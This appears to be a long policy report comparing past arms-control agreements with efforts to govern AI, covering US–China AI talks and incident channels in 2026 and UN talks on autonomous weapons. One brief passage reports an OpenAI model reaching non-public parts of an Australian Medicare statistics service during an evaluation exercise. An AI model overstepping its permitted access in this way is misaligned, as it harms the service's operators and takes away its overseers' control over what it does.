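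The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on the same day as the interim agreement, did better. It limited each side to two sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The reasoning was that if one country could shoot down incoming missiles, its rival would build more of them. Missile defences were also expensive and worked poorly, and the United States shut its only site in 1976, soon after it opened. In 1983 American satellites detected the most serious breach, a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union denied for years that the radar violated the treaty, then admitted in 1989 that it did and tore it down.

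The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years. It ended in June 2002, after President George W. Bush decided that the United States needed defences against smaller states with a few missiles. The limits on missile defences and on offensive missiles had depended on each other, and the next day Russia abandoned START II. That agreement, which had never entered into force, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

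### A class of missile abolished

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors from the other side watching. A total ban made counting simpler, since a single missile in the wrong place proved a breach. Inspectors also kept watch around the clock outside one missile factory in each country.

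Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, after 13 years, but the ban itself had no end date. American officials later traced suspicious tests of a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, back to 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. Russia denied the charge and said that the missile could not reach 500 kilometres, the lower limit of the banned range. If the American account is right, the United States took about 11 years to respond, far too long to deter cheating in the simple model of the previous section. China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range, so by 2019 many American planners saw the limit as a burden whether or not Russia complied.

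### Counting warheads on site

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) finally put warheads under a verified limit. The first, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Wasil and colleagues describe routine inspections, short-notice visits to suspect sites, and teams stationed day and night at some facilities to check every vehicle large enough to carry an item the treaty limited. A joint commission of diplomats, soldiers and engineers met privately several times a year and settled disputes by consensus.

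New START, in force from 2011, cut the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It dropped the permanent teams at missile factories, which were costly, and relied on data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year by each side. At a missile base, the visiting team picked one missile. The hosts opened its nose with the warheads under covers, and the visitors counted the covered objects. They learned how many warheads the missile carried but almost nothing about how they worked. This procedure avoided much of the conflict between openness and secrecy described in the previous section, but only for objects that a person can count. The treaty counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, because bombers normally sit without any on board, so the number available could be well over 1,550.

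The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the Covid-19 pandemic stopped them in 2020, and the inspections never resumed. Russia refused to restart them in August 2022, the US State Department declared it in breach in January 2023, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported his argument that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical caps. For its last three years, the treaty therefore relied mostly on those promises, which the two sides could check by satellite but not by inspection.

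New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding limit for the first time in over half a century. Putin had offered to respect the caps for another year, but President Trump turned this down, called the treaty "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one that would include China. When journalists asked whether the two sides would keep the old limits during talks, his spokeswoman replied "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). Russia declared that it was no longer bound. Each country has more than 5,000 warheads and could exceed the cap without building anything, by loading some of those in storage onto existing missiles.

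China is the hardest country to fit into a nuclear limit. It has at least 600 warheads and has added about 100 a year since 2023. Even at that pace, its whole stockpile would not reach 1,550 until the mid-2030s, and that is the number the United States and Russia could each keep ready for use. An equal cap would therefore leave China free to build for a decade, while a cap at today's numbers would fix its inferiority, much as the 1922 naval ratio fixed Japan's. China's foreign ministry said in February that it would not join disarmament talks "at this stage".

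After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Trump called for three-way talks with China and Russia, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, found no arms-control commitments in the declaration and no date for the dialogue. Trump told Fox News that China would want the United States to give up 2,000 weapons, and that this was "a hard thing to do".

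The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. The omission hints at movement but may mean little. Chinese and American officials last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Beijing declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), adds that the five established nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. He proposes that they freeze the size of their forces while talks go on.

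### The promise not to build the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, is a bargain between unequal sides. States without nuclear weapons promise never to get them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from richer members. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep theirs but promise to negotiate disarmament.

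In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined after the Soviet Union broke up and sent the warheads on their soil to Russia. North Korea is the only state to have joined the treaty, left it and then tested a weapon.

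How much the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons is uncertain. The forecasts assumed that any state able to build a bomb would want one, but many capable states, such as Germany and Japan, had less reason to because they were under American protection. The United States also pressed wavering allies, including South Korea and Taiwan, not to build one. Still, the treaty let governments renounce the bomb without having to guess whether their neighbours had done so, and inspections provided some evidence that they had. Supplier states also found it easier to refuse to sell sensitive equipment once nearly every state had accepted the treaty.

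The disarmament half of the bargain has done worse. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is far below the peak of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but most of the fall came from deals between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War.

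Members review the treaty every five years or so, and the conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row without an agreed result. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft forward. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the main obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. Drafters had already removed a direct call for talks on a successor to New START and all expressions of concern about North Korea's programme.

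The nuclear nonproliferation treaty stays in force without a review document, and delegates from all sides still professed support for it. The 2025 bombing of sites in Iran may do more harm than the failed conference, because a state that accepts inspectors expects some safety in return. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites.

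### Gas with inspectors, germs without

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole category of weapon in all 193 member states. It prohibits any toxic chemical except in types and amounts that suit a peaceful purpose, so the ban can cover a new poison that nobody has listed. Members declare what they hold in tonnes, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the stocks being destroyed and make routine visits to chemical plants.

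Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. Russia and the United States had owned about 94% of the total, so the result depended heavily on two governments that had already decided, near the end of the Cold War, that they did not need chemical weapons. Modern armies have masks and protective suits, as well as conventional weapons that kill more reliably.

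Syria tested the system because its government did find gas useful. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin and chlorine again. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, but serious penalties would have had to come from the UN Security Council, where Wasil and colleagues note that Russia protected Syria with vetoes. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council.

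No member has used the convention's stronger tool, the "challenge inspection." Any member can demand one at any site in another member state at about 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop it. Governments have apparently feared the embarrassment of finding nothing, or a retaliatory demand to inspect one of their own sites.

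The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a similar ban without inspections. Its members report each year on laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, and for years a permanent staff of three supported 187 states. A germ-weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory, and a dangerous stock can fit in a freezer and be regrown from a single vial, so there is no useful unit to count. Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol in the 1990s, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Its ambassador cited the risk to company secrets and said that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities".

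The Soviet Union had helped write the convention and broke it almost at once. From 1973 its Biopreparat organisation employed more than 50,000 people at research and production sites. They made large quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned the scale of this only in 1989, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain.

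Wasil and colleagues blame the cheating on the lack of verification. That is surely part of the explanation, but inspections limited to declared sites might have missed much of it, as the American ambassador's objection implies. Most members have probably kept the ban because germs are poor battlefield weapons that act slowly and can infect the side that uses them. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before there was any treaty.

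### Ozone: a limit that paid

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is not an arms treaty, but it is the most successful global limit on a technology. It phased out the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Its unit adds up different chemicals by the damage they do:

consumption = (production + imports − exports) × ozone-depleting potential

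CFC-11 has an ozone-depletion potential of 1 and halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, has a potential of 10, so a tonne of halon-1301 counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11. Epoch AI similarly converts different chips into H100-equivalents so that they can be compared.

Two further rules led countries to join. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later extended the ban to products that contained them, so a country that stayed outside lost customers and gained little. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by richer members paid to convert their factories. The fund has spent several billion dollars. Every UN member state has joined, and members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals on the list.

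The main cheating came after the phase-out. All production of CFC-11 should have stopped by 2010, but in 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions had been rising since 2012, by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan then linked at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the banned gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. Air samples taken thousands of kilometres away had revealed a violation that official reports missed, but even with this unusually good evidence the discovery took about six years. The delay was tolerable because ozone loss is slow and no country could use CFC-11 to dominate the others.

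It also helped that a few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, could sell the replacements, and it supported a global phase-out in part because rivals would have to make the same change. Once the substitutes were cheap, most users had little reason to break the rules.

### The four tests applied

| Agreement | Could parties count it? | Would they see cheating in time? | Was inspection acceptable? | Did each side keep gaining? | Result |
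|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Yes, tons of large ships | Mostly | Not needed | Until Japan chose expansion | Battleship cap held to the mid-1930s; race moved to cruisers and carriers |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers yes, warheads no | Yes, by satellite | Not needed | Yes | Launchers frozen, warheads multiplied |
| ABM, 1972 | Yes, sites and interceptors | Yes, by satellite | Not needed | Until the US wanted defences | Held for 30 years |
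| INF, 1987 | Yes, any missile was too many | Yes until 2001, slowly afterwards | Yes | Until Russia and the US changed their minds | 2,692 missiles destroyed; ended 2019 |
| START and New START | Yes, warheads and missiles | Yes, while inspections ran | Yes, with warheads covered | Until the Ukraine war and China's build-up | Deep cuts; no limits since February 2026 |
| NPT, 1968 | Yes, nuclear material | Sometimes | Yes, at civilian plants | Yes for most non-nuclear states | Nine nuclear-armed states, not 15 or 20 |
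| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Yes, declared tonnes | At declared sites only | Yes | Yes, for states that did not need gas | 72,304 tonnes destroyed; use in Syria |
| Biological weapons, 1975 | No | No | No | Yes for most, as germs were little use | Soviet programme hidden for 16 years |
| Montreal, 1987 | Yes, weighted tonnes | After about six years | Not needed | Yes, with payments and cheap substitutes | About 99% phased out |

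The fourth column of tests mattered most to how long agreements lasted. The Washington, ABM, INF and New START treaties all passed the counting test, but each ended when a major party decided that it would do better without the limit. Good verification kept suspicion from ending an agreement only while both sides still wanted it.

Several successes also rested on conditions that AI lacks. States often gave up weapons whose worth they had begun to doubt, such as gas, germs and early missile defences, whereas governments and companies expect AI to become more valuable every year. Unlike refrigerator gas, frontier models have no cheap replacement, and a firm that gave up training them would lose its main business.

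The objects in the strongest treaties were also large and slow to build, and their importance changed slowly once the parties had counted them. A large data centre partly fits this description, but a trained model, which is only a file, does not. A cap on training compute could also repeat the mistake of SALT I, which fixed the number of launchers while each launcher became more powerful. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour limits measured in FLOP and cite 10²⁵ as a common figure in proposals, but they warn that better algorithms would soon make any fixed number obsolete. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would after three years allow a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ when the cap was agreed. They suggest that a panel of experts revise the number regularly, and faster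 than the naval powers, which took eight years to deal with cruisers.

AI shares one condition with the ozone case, in that a small number of producers control the chokepoints of the chip supply chain. A rule against trading with outsiders could therefore hurt a country that stayed out, as the Montreal Protocol's rule did in the 1990s. But a country shut out of the chip trade has a strong reason to build its own chip industry, whereas a country that refused to join the Protocol could have gone on making an old and increasingly unwanted chemical for itself.

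## What have governments agreed about AI so far?

The United States and China have agreed only to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of accidents, and neither has shown that the warning system works. They have not agreed to limits like those earlier rivals placed on battleships or missile launchers. Wider groups of states have made promises about testing, research and human rights, but only one set of these promises is in a treaty.

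### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks achieved little. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that this was because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

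The subject came up again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. Anthropic shared Mythos with organisations that wanted to strengthen their defences, a group that grew to 150 in 15 countries. None were Chinese, and Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would cover ways to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

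In September Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a notification system in New York, and days later Trump and Xi approved one in Washington. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, lists two results, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's foreign ministry listed the same two. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. American documents now use this term for AI in general, including systems far short of what researchers call superintelligence. China's published version still uses "AI."

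Trump made clear that the agreement would not slow American companies, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals avoid misreading each other. She does not call it arms control because it restrains neither country's AI work and has no enforcement or verification.

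The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a change of tone from September, but did not say what they would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the two had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention guardrails or the incident channel. Until Beijing confirms the guardrails or someone publishes a text, they are best treated as the American account of what the two leaders discussed.

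American analysts disagree about how ambitious the dialogue should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to lead to modest constraints on both countries' AI. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think both goals are premature. They propose that technical experts from the two countries regularly compare their methods for testing models and reducing specific risks, with neither side making its own safety work depend on the other's. The Geneva talks support their caution. But such an exchange would leave the incentives to race unchanged, since neither government could offer restraint in return for the other's.

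### What nobody has settled about the incident channel

The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to Reuters reporting in VOA (2026), and warnings still depended on direct contact between senior officials. On 5 December, Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc* reported that neither government had announced whether the channel was operating. The same day, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, urged the West and China to set up crisis hotlines for AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami. Relations have become more tense since Shenzhen, after Washington issued a warning about doing business in China and Beijing called it a smear.

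Neither side has said publicly what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel or what the recipient of a warning should do. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, gave three possible examples in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*: a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, and a market crash. Each would need different people to receive the warning, since a central bank can deal with a crash but only a cyber or intelligence agency could trace an intrusion.

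The channel might have to handle cases like one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if a Chinese or American model did the same to the other country's infrastructure, the victim could take it for a deliberate attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds LaRoche's point that the two countries have no shared criteria for deciding when to give notice. Washington would also often depend on a company to tell it about an incident before it could warn Beijing.

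A warning must also be believable. A government that had ordered an attack would have good reason to call it an accident, so its word alone would prove little. The sender could add facts that the other side can check, such as the addresses from which the system is operating, or shut the system down while the other side watches. But those facts may expose weaknesses in the sender's own systems or show how capable its models are. The same conflict between openness and secrecy has made arms inspections difficult, and it will be strongest in the most serious incidents.

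An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to experts quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. One of them, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, proposes a separate military hotline for AI incidents, because automated exchanges between cyber systems could escalate before people can step in. A hotline would address this risk only if both sides also stopped their systems from retaliating on their own.

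### What earlier channels achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed a short memorandum in June 1963, and the link between Washington and Moscow opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones so that leaders could choose their words and translators could work carefully. Operators at both ends worked around the clock and tested the line every hour.

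The hotline's first serious use came during the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it while Soviet ships were nearby. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were doing. Soviet forces could see that the aircraft flew where Johnson had said, which made his message believable. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop advancing into Syria. The hotline sped up both reassurance and threats, but nobody can show that it prevented a war.

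The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 gives firmer evidence, because navies could count the incidents it was meant to prevent. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other at close range, and in May 1967 the destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The agreement told captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, not to aim guns or missile launchers at its ships in mock attacks, and to use agreed signals. Naval officers met privately every year to review complaints, and continued to do so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Serious incidents became much rarer than in the late 1960s, when there were more than 100 a year. Better relations in the early 1970s probably explain some of the fall, but the rules stayed in force after relations worsened. The agreement restricted how crews behaved but did not limit how many ships each navy could build.

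In 1987 the superpowers agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened the next year and handled routine messages instead of emergencies. Staff in Washington and Moscow sent each other standard forms about missile launches and movements of treaty-limited weapons. Under New START alone, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. The system worked because treaties specified exactly which events required a message, and because daily traffic kept the line and its staff ready.

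Washington and Moscow extended the centres to cyber incidents in 2013, which makes them the closest precedent for an AI channel. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Russia against interfering with the American election. Moscow replied that it would look into the matter, and the channel gave Washington no way to compel an admission. American officials later found no sign that Russian hackers had changed votes, though they could not tell whether the warning was the reason.

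China's record with crisis channels is worse than the Soviet Union's. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Some Chinese officials have compared crisis channels to seat belts that encourage drivers to speed, because they suspect American forces will operate closer to China if the risks seem manageable.

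Communication between the American and Chinese armed forces shows signs of improvement. They held crisis-communication talks in Washington in early November and talks on encounters at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing announced in September, has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it. A working definition of an AI incident will probably take longer, because the memorandum covers ships and aircraft and can draw on half a century of precedent.

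### Agreements among more countries

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 was the most widely supported early statement on AI risk. In it, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration created no duties, and although later agreements are more specific, most have fewer parties or no legal force.

| Agreement | Who takes part | What they promise | Legal force | Does it limit anything? |
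|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | United States, China | To exchange views and report incidents | None | No, it informs |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | None | No, it informs |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan | To assess risks to rights and offer remedies | Binding on states that ratify it, once five have | Some uses of AI, but not capability |
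| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Ten founding members, without China | To share research and test models together | None | No, it informs |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members | A yearly scientific report and a yearly meeting | None | No, they inform |

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, according to a November report in The Next Web. The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Its promise of shared alerts overlaps with the US–China channel and has the same weakness, since signatories decide for themselves what is serious. The companies' signatures still matter, because OpenAI and Anthropic would usually learn of an incident with their own models before any government did.

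The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must make sure that public bodies, and companies acting for them, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. They must also consider banning or suspending uses they judge incompatible with those values. Each state can apply the convention's duties directly to other private companies or deal with them in some other way. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It could therefore restrict police use of facial recognition, for example, while having no effect on a race to build more capable models or weapons. The convention has no inspectors. Members report to a conference of the parties, which can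 comment but cannot impose penalties.

The network of AI safety institutes, which are government offices that study and test advanced models, began work in November 2024. Its members run joint exercises to compare their methods on the same model. The United States and Britain have since dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. The network's members cannot order a company to change or withhold a model, but their work together may help any future limit. Governments would need an agreed way to measure capability before they could cap it, as the naval powers needed a common definition of a ship's tonnage.

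The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve as individuals and write a yearly summary of the evidence for governments, without recommending policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all member states, and the Assembly set its first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Because all countries are included, the panel can claim to speak for more than the AI powers, but the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members.

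On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the proposal. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit, also wants a global agreement, according to *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (Associated Press, 2026).

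A framework agreement that sets no limits can still lead to one that does. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to little more than research and cooperation on the ozone layer, but two years later they agreed to the cuts in the Montreal Protocol. The United States, home of the largest CFC producer, pushed hard for those cuts, whereas on AI it is the main opponent of a global approach. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump rejected worldwide regulation on the same day that Xi asked for cooperation on safety.

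## What have the talks on military AI produced?

Diplomats met in Geneva in November 2026 to negotiate rules for weapons that choose their own targets. On 21 November they agreed to continue drafting the rules until 2028, but did not decide whether they would be legally binding. Governments have made other promises about military AI, including one by the United States and China about nuclear weapons, but none of these is a treaty.

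### How one state can stop a text

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone that a pilot steers by video link is not autonomous in this sense, however advanced its software. Some autonomous weapons are older than modern AI. Since about 1980, American warships have carried guns that track incoming missiles by radar and can open fire on their own.

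The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. Members add protocols to the convention, each on one kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that join it. Members held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

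Members decide by consensus, so any government can block a ban, an agenda or a timetable by objecting. At the 2021 review conference, the United States, Russia and Israel were among those who resisted a stronger mandate, and members agreed only that the experts would continue their work, as Vårt Land's *Null framgang i arbeidet for å forby drapsroboter* (2021) reported. At the 2026 conference, members could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The official record does not name the objectors.

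Campaigners think some states abuse the consensus rule. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch accused them of "weaponizing the consensus-based decision-making". India, Japan and South Korea value the CCW because the major military powers take part. South Africa wants negotiations on new rules, but it has also warned against moving the subject to another forum.

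### The elements of September 2026

In 2023 members told the expert group to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. Liu (2025), a researcher in Singapore, doubted in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the group would reach consensus, and thought treaty negotiations might not start until after 2026 even if it did. The group did reach consensus, on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, but treaty negotiations will not start before 2027, as Liu had thought possible.

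The most useful thing the experts produced is a definition of autonomous weapons, which covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in. It excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the timing and the specific target or group of targets. In a transcript published by the United Nations, in den Bosch explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers have picked out, such as a particular formation. The definition therefore covers a missile sent to attack any tanks it finds in a valley, but not one sent at a column of tanks that scouts have found.

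The elements also list measures that states should take to comply with the law of war:

- keep weapons under a responsible human chain of command
- limit the scale, duration and area of an operation and the types of target
- make sure, where feasible, that people can stop or disable the weapon
- guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much

Responsibility stays with people and cannot pass to a machine.

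According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), changes that Russia, the United States and others insisted on also removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the chair deleted one whole paragraph, which Austria later said had covered manufacturing. The chair did so because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, and replacing it with "should" would have weakened duties that states already had.

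The remaining text is close to existing law. Commentary from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, concluded that the report "does little more than reiterate" that law, and Türkiye stated for the record that every "must" in it only restates existing obligations. Still, the agreed definition removes an old objection to a treaty. When the US State Department rejected treaty talks in 2023, it complained that states had "basic disagreements" about which weapons they were discussing (Breaking Defense, 2023). In September 2026 American diplomats praised the definition but still opposed a treaty, so confusion about terms was probably never their main objection.

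### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most treaty proposals have two tiers. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully or that states find unacceptable, and regulate the rest. Under the law of war, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. They cannot meet these duties with a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and few governments would defend such a weapon in principle.

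The dispute is over whether the banned tier should include weapons that are not already illegal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people, and a rule that other autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the reasons. A sensor may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, and a civilian bus that carried troops may be carrying only civilians when a weapon finds it. The CCW group adopted neither proposal.

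China has proposed a two-tier scheme too, but its banned tier is much narrower. In a 2022 paper it described "unacceptable" weapons by a list of features that includes being impossible to switch off once launched, a feature hardly any army would want.

The ICRC's proposal would ban the use of a small drone that hunts for human shapes in a two-kilometre zone for 20 minutes. In the American view, the drone would probably be lawful if the commander had good reason to expect only enemy fighters in the zone. Under China's list it would be acceptable because it stops by itself. All three positions fit the phrase "ban some, regulate the rest", so states can agree on the phrase and still disagree about whether to allow this drone.

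### What counts as human control

No government in the Geneva talks argues for weapons free of all human control, but governments differ over when a person has to exercise it. An operator might approve each strike, watch the weapon and be able to stop it, or set its targets, area and time limit in advance and then leave it to operate. In 2025, when the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the chair raised the last option by asking whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon picks a target (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). Italy's delegation described the September 2026 text as accepting both direct and indirect control.

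Requiring a person to approve each strike, which sounds like the strictest rule, can mean little. Someone who confirms a target every few seconds, with no time to check it, is mostly approving the machine's choice. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy jet as threats and shot both down, killing three airmen. People were part of the process, but they relied on the system's output.

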